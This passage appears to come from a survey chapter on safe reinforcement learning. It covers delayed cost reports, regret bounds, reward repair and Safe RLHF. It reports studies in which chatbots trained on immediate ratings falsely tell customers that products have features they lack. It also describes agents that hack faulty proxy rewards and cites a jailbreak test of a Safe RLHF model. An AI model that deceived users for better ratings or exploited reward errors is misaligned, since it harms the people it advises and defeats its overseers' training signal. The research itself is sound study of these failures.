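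When the agent switches to the road, ten reports on its old policy have yet to arrive. When they do, they raise the penalty per unit of cost from 1.5 to 6.5. A penalty that high can make the agent avoid harmless actions if the model overestimates their cost even slightly.

With a cost limit of 0.3, the delay makes the agent alternate between long runs of the short cut and the road. If reports are immediate, it takes the short cut three times at the start and never twice in a row after that. If they are ten episodes late, it takes the short cut 13 times in a row, then the road 34 times, and then repeats. The average cost of 0.28 meets the limit, but the harm comes in long bursts.

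Control engineers have long known that delay can destabilise a system. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) surveys the effects of delay on learning agents, which include overshoot, broken constraints and instability. The survey mostly covers late observations and actions. If a car travels at 20 metres per second and its position readings arrive half a second late, it is 10 metres further on than the latest reading shows. The policy can compensate if it also receives a record of its recent actions, or if a model predicts the present position. Neither remedy replaces a cost report that has not yet arrived, because the agent may know exactly where it is and still not know that being there does harm.

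*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* deals with a related lag. If the penalty starts only once average cost exceeds the limit, and the cost estimates are delayed, the penalty falls behind the policy. The proposed method starts earlier. It takes a batch of recent episodes and computes two averages of their cost: the plain one, and one that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty. With the paper's settings, the price is

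0.1 × (plain average + weighted average − limit),

kept between 0 and 10. A short search finds the price, since the weighted average itself depends on it. If every episode costs 15 and the limit is 25, the price is 0.5, although the policy is within the limit.

In a task with a four-legged robot, cost exceeded the limit at 6.7% of policy updates under this rule, compared with 38.7% under the ordinary Lagrangian method, and final reward was almost the same. A version that started its penalty at a fixed point, half the limit, still exceeded the limit at 24.8% of updates, so the early start explains only part of the improvement. But the main tests used costs from the current batch of episodes, and if the reports for those episodes have not arrived, this rule has no costs to work from either.

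### How much delay costs in the long run

Theorists measure the price of delay as regret, the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight. Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, prove a bound on regret when losses arrive late. Their main assumptions are:

- There are S states and A actions, and the agent runs K episodes of H steps, all from the same starting state.
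- The probabilities of moving between states are fixed but unknown.
- Each step has a loss between 0 and 1. The losses may differ from episode to episode, but they and the delays are fixed before training begins.
- The agent sees its states and actions at once. It learns the loss of every step it took in an episode, but only after that episode's delay.
- A loss due after the last episode never arrives.

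If D is the sum of the delays over all episodes, then with high probability the regret is at most of the order of

H^(5/2) × √(SAK) + H³ × √D,

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with K or D.

If every report is 100 episodes late, then over 10,000 episodes D is a million and √D is 1,000. With a delay of one episode, √D would be 100, so a delay a hundred times as long makes this term only ten times as large. The term's average per episode also shrinks as training goes on.

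The factor H³ makes the guarantee weak in practice. With ten steps per episode and a delay of 100, the delay term after 10,000 episodes is a million, but the agent's total loss cannot exceed 100,000. The bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after about a million episodes. However, some delay term is unavoidable: an earlier lower bound, which Kulkarni and colleagues cite, shows that in the hardest cases every algorithm has one of at least the order of H × √D, or 10,000 in this example. Both results concern a single loss, with no separate cost limit.

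In *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback*, Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022) derive the square root in the regret bound by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that has no delays and sees one episode ahead. For a step size η, the imaginary agent's regret is about HS/η. The real agent drifts away from the imaginary one while reports are outstanding, which adds at most about η × H² × (SAK + D) to its regret. Larger steps reduce the first part and increase the second. At the best step size the two parts are equal, and their sum grows with the square root of SAK + D. When D is the larger term, making the delay four times as long halves the best step size.

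The short-cut example has the same trade-off. With a limit of 0.3 and reports arriving ten episodes late, reducing the step size from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the first peak in the price from 4.55 to about 1.37. But the agent then takes the short cut 39 times before it first stops.

Kulkarni and colleagues also found a case where deliberately delaying an estimate helps. To judge a policy, their agent needs to know how often it reaches a given state and takes a given action. Earlier methods estimated this immediately from past episodes, but those episodes came from older policies that might seldom have visited the state. The new method counts how many later episodes it takes for the agent to reach that state and take that action again. If the chance is 5% per episode, the count averages 20. Because the policy keeps changing, the agent randomly discards some later episodes so that the rest resemble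 episodes of the old policy, and corrects the count accordingly. The main term of the regret bound then grows with √S, where S is the number of states, rather than with S as in the best earlier bounds. The deliberate delay does not change the order of the bound.

### An early guess that a late report corrects

An agent does not have to choose between guessing and waiting. Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence*, study a learner that receives its feedback m rounds late and uses a guess until then. Each update applies

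next guess + (late report − the guess it replaces).

If the learner guessed 0.2 and the report shows 1, the update adds the missing 0.8.

Without constraints, the learner's regret grows with the square root of the sum of the guesses' squared errors, so good guesses remove most of the regret that delay adds, and the learner still has a guarantee when the guesses are bad. With constraints, and without knowing how much the best decision will change over time, total violation over T rounds grows no faster than √T, even when cautious rounds are not allowed to offset violations in other rounds. The theory requires convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and the objectives of neural network policies are generally not convex.

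The correction also requires the learner to remember which decision each report belongs to. *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2026) considers a learner that can track only C pending rounds and permanently loses the feedback from the rest. If each report shows how the loss would change with a slightly different decision, the learner keeps nearly the usual guarantees as long as C grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If each report gives only the loss, the usual bounds grow by factors of 1 + σ/C, where σ is the largest number of reports outstanding at once. With 1,000 reports outstanding and room to track 100, this factor is 11.

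### Why immediate ratings reward raised expectations

So far the early guess has been wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent. When the agent gives people advice, it can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's ratings or comparisons of its answers. They distinguish two estimates of what an interaction is worth to a person:

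- The foresight value is the benefit the person expects, given what they believe after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the benefit a world model expects, given its own estimate of the facts.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, but the only television in stock is 4K, and the chatbot has this information. A suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot claims that the television is 8K and the customer is 95% sure this is true, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but the hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0.

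Ratings given at the end of the conversation follow the foresight value, so answers that raise the user's expectations get better ratings. Training on these ratings makes such answers more likely, including the false claim, even if the chatbot has no intention to deceive. Training on ratings given after the television arrives would favour the truthful answer.

Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and letting customers buy the wrong products would harm them, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model acts as a world model, predicting what the customer will do and what will follow. The evaluator sees this prediction before judging the conversation. The world model can estimate the facts without using the conversation, so nothing the chatbot says can make that estimate too favourable.

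### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that help people choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. Each task had ten categories, such as televisions and laptops. Every conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot saw all of this, but the customer had to ask about the features, and in some versions about the prices too. Each customer had one requirement that the choice had to meet.

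True utility was 0 if the customer chose nothing and −1 if the choice failed the requirement. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If the only two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the more expensive one scores 0.77.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two conversations was more satisfactory. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and a separate test set of 1,200 examples.

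The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. PPO first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the chatbot to score well on that model.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | after a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
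| PPO | immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction was almost perfect, but the average customer would have been better off buying nothing, and true utility fell as training went on. Feedback based on simulated outcomes reversed this, but satisfaction was lower. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern in the restaurant and course tasks.

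In one test conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although its resolution was unspecified. The chatbot trained on simulated outcomes correctly recommended the $1,438 television.

The simulated outcomes in these runs were deliberately incomplete, which allowed other mistakes. For example, one customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on simulated outcomes called the $950 model the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. An evaluator who learns only that the purchase met the requirement has no reason to mark the chatbot down. When Liang and colleagues gave the evaluator the full information, satisfaction aligned with true utility.

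### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama-3-8B chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on simulated outcomes, with 200 online participants. For each of ten shopping scenarios drawn from the test set, ten people used one chatbot and ten used the other. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

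| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differed between the chatbots, so they could not have shown which one gave better advice. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

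The differences in the other rows are large, but the evidence is narrower than 200 participants suggests. The study covers only ten scenarios, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance, so people in the same scenario and group could receive the same answers. Participants were also assigned their requirements and made only imaginary purchases. People who have spent their own money might question a chatbot's claims more closely.

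A separate study compared the simulated judge, Llama-3.1-70B, with people in ten scenarios with 30 participants each. The model always preferred the same shop as the majority, and its choices of what to buy matched people's 95% of the time. The agreement on shops is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to estimate its rate precisely. A judge that agreed with the majority three times out of four would still match it in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time.

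### Does the simulator have to be accurate?

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can be imperfect because its errors do not depend on what the chatbot says, and so do not reward it for distorting its answers. They tested this by using Llama-2-7B, the model they were training, as the simulator. After training with PPO, true utility was 0.12 with this simulator, 0.18 with the larger one and −0.71 with immediate feedback. The much weaker simulator thus kept most of the gain over immediate feedback, and the difference between the two simulators is little more than the reported uncertainty.

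This is good evidence for tasks where the outcome is easy to predict. Here, the simulator mainly had to check whether a product had a listed feature, rather than predict whether a dishwasher would leak after a year or how a student would do on a course. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a language model may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

Their argument also covers only one way for training to exploit an error. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator stops the chatbot from earning better judgements through persuasion, but it can still earn them through what it recommends. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that one brand of dishwasher never leaks. Conversations that end with a purchase of that brand are then judged too favourably, so training makes the chatbot recommend it more often, though everything it tells the customer may be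 true. The chatbot's advice shifts towards products the simulator overrates, just as an agent that picks the action with the lowest cost estimate favours actions whose costs are underestimated.

### Harms that appear after the waiting time

Even real outcomes are incomplete if the evaluator stops watching too soon. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the error this leaves. If the evaluator sees N steps after the interaction, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

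γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a step is a day and rewards range from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.99, the possible error is 99 with no further observation, 73 after 30 days and 2.5 after a year.

The possible error shrinks because later events count for less, not because the evaluator has seen them. At γ = 0.999, it has only fallen from 999 to 693 after a year. If a harm in ten years matters as much as one today, the evaluator has no reason, based on this bound, to stop watching at any point.

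Methods for late feedback usually ignore reports that arrive after a cut-off too. *Rectified Pessimistic-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Continuum-armed Bandit with Constraints* (2022) covers rewards and costs that both arrive after random delays, and excludes reports delayed by more than a set number of rounds. It still proves that regret and constraint violation grow more slowly than the number of rounds. But the delay and the size of a harm can be linked, and Jin and colleagues note that such dependence is very common in practice. If the worst harms take the longest to appear, a cut-off excludes the most important reports.

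A cut-off on feedback can steer the agent towards slow harms. Suppose one product fails after a week and another after two years, each failure has a cost of 1, and the agent counts only complaints that arrive within 90 days. The agent then measures a cost of 1 for the first product and 0 for the second. Raising the penalty on measured cost pushes the agent towards the second product, although both do the same harm. A longer window would catch this failure but miss any that happen after it closes. A simulated outcome can replace the missing report, but no real report will arrive in time to correct it, so a slow harm that the simulator also misses still counts as 0.

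## How can the model itself be corrected during training?

Raising the price of cost cannot correct a cost model that predicts 0 for a harmful short cut, so the model itself has to change. The usual way to change it during training is a loop:

1. Train a policy on the current model.
2. Run the policy and record what it does.
3. Have people judge the recorded episodes.
4. Update the model to fit their judgements, and return to step 1.

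In the example of the road and the short cut, the first policy takes the short cut, people mark it as harmful, and the updated model predicts a cost near 1 for it. The next policy takes the road, unless the model also underestimates the cost of another route. In that case the agent takes that route, and the second round of judgements reveals the error. Each round lets the agent do some harm, unless a reliable simulator replaces the real environment.

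### Why people should judge the current policy

A learned model of a large environment has far more errors than people can check, but most of them hardly affect the agent. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which reward errors matter when training gradually shifts a policy's probabilities. In their simplest case, an output's score rises at a rate equal to

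probability of the output × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

An output that the policy almost never produces has little influence, even if its reward is badly wrong. An output whose reward is below average generally doesn't become more likely. The errors most likely to do harm are therefore rewards that are too high for things the policy already does. For costs, these are underestimates along the agent's usual routes.

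If the model gives the best action a low reward, the policy chooses that action less often and the mistake goes untested. An error that is harmless now can also become harmful later. The guarantee that rare errors don't matter holds only if their starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. With rewards wrong by up to 2, feature vectors of length 1 and a tolerance of 1%, the limit is about 5 in ten million after one unit of training time and 2 in a hundred billion after two. The proof covers a simple policy that makes a single choice, but it gives a reason to keep collecting judgements as the policy changes.

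Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested which behaviour is most useful to label. They first trained an agent to cross a square to a goal, using comparisons between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. Common methods choose these stretches at random from all past experience, or pick those on which several reward models disagree most. Both methods mostly selected behaviour from places the current policy no longer visited. Labels for this behaviour may improve the reward model overall, but they do little for the policy. The agent learned much faster when the comparisons covered only recent behaviour.

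They then tested this on six walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks. Their method asked about behaviour from the ten most recent episodes and drew half of the critic's training data from the same episodes. With the same number of scripted labels, it clearly beat two established methods on the walking and running tasks. It performed worse when 20% or 50% of the questions came from all past experience instead. The method also included other changes, but tests that added them one at a time confirmed that asking about recent behaviour helped. These tasks had no cost limit, so they measure how fast an agent learns rather than how much harm it avoids.

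### Repairing a reward function

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the loop to correct a proxy reward, a reward function that stands in for what people want. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), keeps the proxy and adds a learned correction g:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(state, action, next state).

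If the proxy leaves out a harm, g can add the missing penalty as a negative number, much as McKinnon and Schoellig's robot added its past errors to its predicted costs.

In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the repaired reward. It then runs this policy and a reference policy, which may come from simple rules or a few human demonstrations. People compare episodes from one policy with episodes from the other, and a neural network learns g from all the comparisons so far. The loss that training minimises has three parts:

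- The ordinary preference loss is high when the repaired reward disagrees with people's choices.
- For pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly, a penalty on g(first episode)² + g(second episode)² discourages any correction.
- For pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, a penalty on g(preferred episode)² discourages raising the reward of the better episode.

Here, g of an episode is the discounted sum of its corrections. Together, the three parts favour lowering the reward of bad behaviour and leaving other rewards unchanged. The weight on both penalties falls as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the method can still raise rewards if the comparisons require it.

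A small example shows why the direction of the correction matters. Suppose there are three routes, and the reference policy always takes the road:

| Route | True reward | Proxy reward | If g raises the road by 4 | If g lowers the short cut by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | −2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Tunnel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The first policy takes the short cut, and a person who compares it with the road prefers the road. The proxy gives this choice a probability of σ(0 − 1), or 27%. Raising the road's score by 4 or lowering the short cut's by 4 would increase the probability to σ(3), or 95%, so the ordinary preference loss is the same for both corrections. But if the road's score is raised, the agent takes the road from then on, while if the short cut's is lowered, it takes the tunnel, which is the best route. PBRR's third term favours lowering the short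 cut's score, because that adds no penalty, while raising the road's adds one proportional to 16.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that in a case like this one comparison is enough, however many routes there are. A method that compared random pairs among 100 routes would need 50 comparisons on average to get one that included the overrated route.

The paper also describes a case in which PBRR fails. Suppose a ferry has a true reward of 2 but a proxy reward of −1. After the correction, the agent takes the tunnel. People prefer the tunnel to the road, and the model also ranks it higher, so no later comparison leads the agent to try the ferry.

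### How well reward repair worked

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks in which training on the proxy reward goes badly wrong. A program that knew the true reward produced the labels, with some randomness.

| Task | Fault in the proxy reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | It leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | It puts the cost of treatment ahead of health | 1,521 |
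| Merging onto a motorway | It rewards average speed, so cars block the slip road | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Standing at a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered | 361 |

The comparisons overlap heavily. In the pandemic task, comparing every episode of one policy with every episode of the other yields 6,241 pairs from only 79 episodes of each.

One rival method learned a reward function from scratch, using feedback on the pairs for which five networks' predictions differed most. Another followed *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which also adds a learned correction to a prior reward but uses only the ordinary preference loss. Others kept the trained policy close to the reference policy.

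After two rounds, PBRR outperformed every other method in three tasks and matched learning from scratch in the motorway task. By the end, it matched or beat all of them, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in every task. These comparisons use true reward averaged over three runs. In a later check with nine runs, PBRR was significantly better than each other method at some point in every task except the motorway one, and no other method was significantly better than PBRR once feedback had begun.

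The tomato task shows how the other methods fail. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model trained from scratch rewarded the agent for standing on any tomato square, so the agent stayed on one instead of watering the rest. The residual method's agent headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. Its comparisons covered only that part of the grid, so the model ended up giving those squares too much reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran PBRR with the ordinary loss alone, the model gave too much reward to the squares that the reference policy visited, as happened with the road in the example above.

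### What the theorems cover

The main theorem concerns regret, measured here in lost reward. It assumes that:

- there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows how actions change the state
- the true reward of an episode is a weighted sum of d known features, with limits on the size of the weights and features
- people's choices follow the logistic formula for preferences.

Regret over T rounds then grows no faster than √T with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A second theorem gives the same bound when the agent must learn how actions change the state.

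These theorems cover a version of PBRR with extra exploration. When comparing a policy with the reference policy would provide too little information, this version takes the policies that could still be the best and compares the two whose difference is most uncertain. The experiments on the four benchmark tasks left out this step because finding such pairs is impractical with neural networks. The bound matches, up to a constant, that of an earlier method with no proxy reward. It therefore shows that starting from a bad proxy does no lasting damage in this setting, but it does not show that a proxy reduces the number of comparisons needed.

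Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the theorem in three random environments with six states and three actions. Over 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T in the second half of training. To get this result, they had to make the algorithm far more confident than the theory permits, because at the theoretical setting it never ruled out any policy.

Another theorem shows that, in the version without extra exploration, if the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem assumes error-free labels, comparisons of every episode the two policies could produce, and a model that fits all the labels. It also assumes that people judge an episode by how far its actions fall short of the best ones, but the labels in the experiments depended on total reward.

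### Inferring a cost limit from comparisons

PBRR combines success and harm into a single number, while PbCRL, a method from Li and colleagues, keeps cost separate and learns the cost limit as well. People compare pairs of episodes and also mark each episode as safe or unsafe. The model should give safe episodes a total cost below 0 and unsafe ones a total above 0, and the policy must keep its average predicted cost at or below 0.

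A model can rank episodes correctly by cost, and correctly classify each one as safe or unsafe, but still underestimate the average cost. Suppose the true limit is 25, and a policy has a cost of 10 in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth. Its average cost is 29, so it breaks the limit. A model that scores the nine safe episodes at −0.2 and the unsafe one at 1.5 ranks and classifies them all correctly. But the average score is −0.03, so the policy appears to be within the limit. Real costs often follow this pattern, because one collision tends to lead to others.

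PbCRL changes the verdict part of the loss by adding what Li and colleagues call a dead zone, of width δ:

P(episode is unsafe) = σ(predicted cost − δ).

With δ = 1, an unsafe episode needs a score of 2.5 to fit as well as 1.5 did before. The average score in the example then rises to 0.07, and the policy correctly appears to break the limit. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives every unsafe episode a higher predicted cost than the ordinary loss would after the same number of training steps. The proof assumes that training can adjust each episode's predicted cost independently. It doesn't show that the higher predictions end up at the right level, so δ still needs tuning.

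Another term in the loss encourages the model to assign different costs to different episodes. If the costs are too similar, they give the policy little guidance, however heavily cost is penalized. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, adding this term lowered the cost halfway through training from 24.8 to 18.4 and raised the final reward from 20.7 to 23.4. When Li and colleagues made the term's weight ten times larger, the final reward fell to 6.5.

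The cost model first learns from 18,000 stored labels. During policy training, it also learns from 2,000 new labels that people give to the current policy's behaviour. The method also adjusts δ by comparing the share of episodes that people mark as unsafe with the share that the model predicts. If people mark 30% as unsafe and the model predicts only 20%, the model is underestimating the risk.

### Results for constraint inference

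Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on six simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. A script with access to the true cost supplied the labels. The table gives average cost per episode in the three navigation tasks, with reward in brackets. "Ordinary loss" is a method that learns its costs without PbCRL's additions. RLSF is the method that gives every step the label of its segment.

| Task and cost limit | True cost known | PbCRL | RLSF | Ordinary loss |
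|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 8.2 (5.8) | 27.0 (24.3) |
| Pushing an object, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 20.1 (1.1) | 41.9 (4.1) |
| Pressing buttons, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 4.3 (−2.0) | 50.8 (9.0) |

PbCRL kept average cost within the limit in all three tasks, as well as in three running tasks and two driving scenarios. RLSF was again too cautious. With the ordinary loss, the average predicted cost in the goal task settled at 0.12, very close to the learned limit of 0, but the real cost was 35% above the true limit.

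The accuracy of the cost models would not have revealed this. In the goal task, the ordinary model classified 85% of episodes correctly, compared with 87% for PbCRL. In the button task, it was slightly more accurate than PbCRL (82% against 80%), yet the policy trained with it exceeded the limit by more than a quarter.

The later labels also helped. With stored labels alone, PbCRL's average cost was 22.7 in the goal task and 37.5 in the pushing task, both above the limit. Adding the 2,000 labels from the current policy brought both averages below the limit, though the agent earned less reward. The goal task is better evidence that these labels helped, because the improvement in the pushing task is smaller than the spread between runs.

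The stored episodes came from an agent trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which normally requires a cost function. A designer without one would have to find episodes elsewhere, and those episodes might resemble the final policy's behaviour less closely.

### Repairing a model or starting again

Repair needs fewer labels when the existing model is mostly right, because the correction is simpler than the whole function. In the motorway task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried a proxy that lacked the reward for speed, and a single round of comparisons repaired it. When the proxy erred in the unexpected direction, by penalising visits to some of the tomatoes, PBRR still came close to the best possible reward but needed more comparisons.

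At the other extreme, they replaced the proxy for the tomato task with a neural network with random weights. PBRR did not recover, and they suggest learning from scratch when no informative proxy exists. Repair is the natural choice for a cost model that misses one short cut. If the model's predictions are unrelated to harm, keeping it only adds errors that the correction must undo.

In each round, PBRR keeps the proxy but resets the weights of the network for its correction, g, and retrains it on every comparison so far. This guards against the forgetting that Chirra and colleagues suspected when they kept only recent labels. PbCRL instead continues training the same cost model, but adds the new labels to the stored ones.

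The two methods also require different judgements from people. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticises related methods for needing separate judgements of task success and safety, when real preferences mix the two. PBRR avoids this problem by accepting a single overall preference, but it has no cost limit. PbCRL has one, but it requires people to judge safety separately.

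### Too few labels, and wrong ones

Even the methods that use less feedback still need a lot of it. At one minute per comparison, a round of the pandemic task would take a person 104 hours, and a round of the motorway task would take six. Choosing episodes with unfamiliar states, as Chirra and colleagues do, can reduce the amount of feedback needed, but errors that don't appear in any labelled episode will remain.

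Random labeling mistakes matter less when there are enough labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons were labeled wrongly, but the scaling trend from clean labels still held. The theory behind the trend does require more comparisons when labels are noisy. In the tomato task, PBRR tolerated slightly noisier labels but did worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the noise setting. For example, doubling it reduces a label's chance of being correct from 90% to 75%.

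Li and colleagues list as a limitation that PbCRL assumes feedback is free of errors. In the goal task, they measured the distance between the learned and true cost distributions. It rose from 16.8 with clean labels to 36.8 with 10% errors and 82.8 with 30%. At 30%, PbCRL was no better than the ordinary loss (79.6).

Real people can be less reliable than these simulations assume. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human comparisons for two sets of recordings of a simulated robot hand, and found that 60% and 55% of them contradicted the task's reward function. Adding more labels like these would make a model of that function worse. People may have been judging something the reward function does not measure. In that case the labels are not exactly mistakes, but they still cannot teach a model the function.

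Mistakes that follow a pattern are also harder to filter out. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated labellers whose errors depended on what the behaviour looked like. In most of these settings, a leading method designed to resist label noise did worse than a method without this protection.

### When the reference policy has the same fault

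A comparison reveals a harm only if one episode contains more of it than the other. If the trained policy and the reference policy both take the harmful shortcut in every episode, the harm cancels out of every comparison, and PBRR gets no signal to correct it. The guarantee that the final policy is at least as good as the reference doesn't rule out this harm, because the reference takes the shortcut too.

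Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the reference policy with a random one, and performance hardly changed. They argue that the reference policy needs to cover different states and actions from the trained policy, but doesn't need to perform well. Using a random policy is practical in a simulator, but collecting comparisons from a car that steers at random would be unacceptable on a real road.

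Another option is to compare episodes of the trained policy with each other. When these comparisons made up half of the total, PBRR did worse in the early rounds of two tasks and in the later rounds of a third, though in the pandemic task it eventually overtook the standard version. In PbCRL, people judge each episode safe or unsafe by comparing it with the limit instead of with another episode, so they can reject the short cut even if every recorded episode contains it.

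### New errors from the repair

A correction can introduce new errors. PBRR's two penalties reduce this risk by discouraging changes to the reward for good behaviour, but they apply to the total correction over an episode. If g adds 5 to one step of a good episode and subtracts 5 from another, the total is 0 (ignoring discounting), so there is no penalty, although both steps now have the wrong reward. A policy that learns to reach only the overrated step would receive too much reward.

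The next round of comparisons can catch such an error, but nobody checks for errors after the last round. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the repaired rewards by using them to train new policies from different random starting points. The new policies came close to the best possible reward in the motorway, insulin and pandemic tasks. When the researchers continued training for much longer than they had during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the motorway and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. They recommend training any later policy for the same number of steps as the policies whose behaviour people judged.

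## What happens when language models are trained on learned cost models?

Developers can train a language model under a cost limit much as they would train a robot. The prompt is the starting state, each word or part of a word is an action, and the finished answer is the episode. A reward model scores the answer for helpfulness, and a cost model scores it for harm. Both are usually language models with a final layer that outputs a single number. The cost model learns from people's judgements because no sensor measures the harm in an answer.

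### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a cost limit to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowdworkers marked each answer safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm such as violence and privacy violations. They then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of giving one overall preference. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% on overall preference.

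The cost model learns from both the harm rankings and the safety labels. If people judged answer A more harmful than answer B, the loss for the pair is

−ln σ(C(A) − C(B)) − ln σ(s_A × C(A)) − ln σ(s_B × C(B)),

where C is the predicted cost, σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes A's cost above B's. The other two push unsafe answers above 0 and safe answers below 0. If A is unsafe and B is safe, scores of 2 and −1 give a loss of 0.49, while the reverse scores give 6.49.

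The policy then trains on

(helpfulness − price × harm) / (1 + price),

so at a price of 3, harm has three quarters of the total weight. An extra penalty keeps the policy close to the model from which the round started. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a predicted cost of at most 0, but this was too hard to enforce, so they limited the average instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. As before, a limit on the average still allows some bad answers.

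The penalty weight depends on a moving average of the cost model's scores. At a weight of 1 and a step size of 0.01, an average 2 above the limit raises the weight by about 2%. Because the scores are predictions, a harmful answer that the cost model scores as very safe lowers the weight, even under the stricter limit of −3.

### Three rounds of new labels

Dai and colleagues corrected the cost model between rounds of policy training. They started with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave both harmless and harmful answers. In each round, crowdworkers judged answers from the current model, as in preference-based reward repair. The researchers trained the reward and cost models on these judgments, then trained the policy again. From the second round, they also tried prompts designed to draw out harmful answers from the current model, and added the successful ones to the training prompts.

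On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human ratings also improved by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to beating the original model in about 89% and 80% of comparisons. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost penalty, between 0.01 and 100. Extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but the adjustable weight did best, according to GPT-4's judgments.

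The cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. Its accuracy fell when the researchers introduced the attack prompts, which were probably harder to judge. Accuracy on one round's test data is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the next round's answers.

The low rate of harmful answers did not hold for every set of attacks either. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested a Safe RLHF model on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks, and human evaluators judged 43% of the model's answers unsafe.

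*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods. One replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and the other turns the constrained problem into supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

### Does ranking make harmless answers look harmful?

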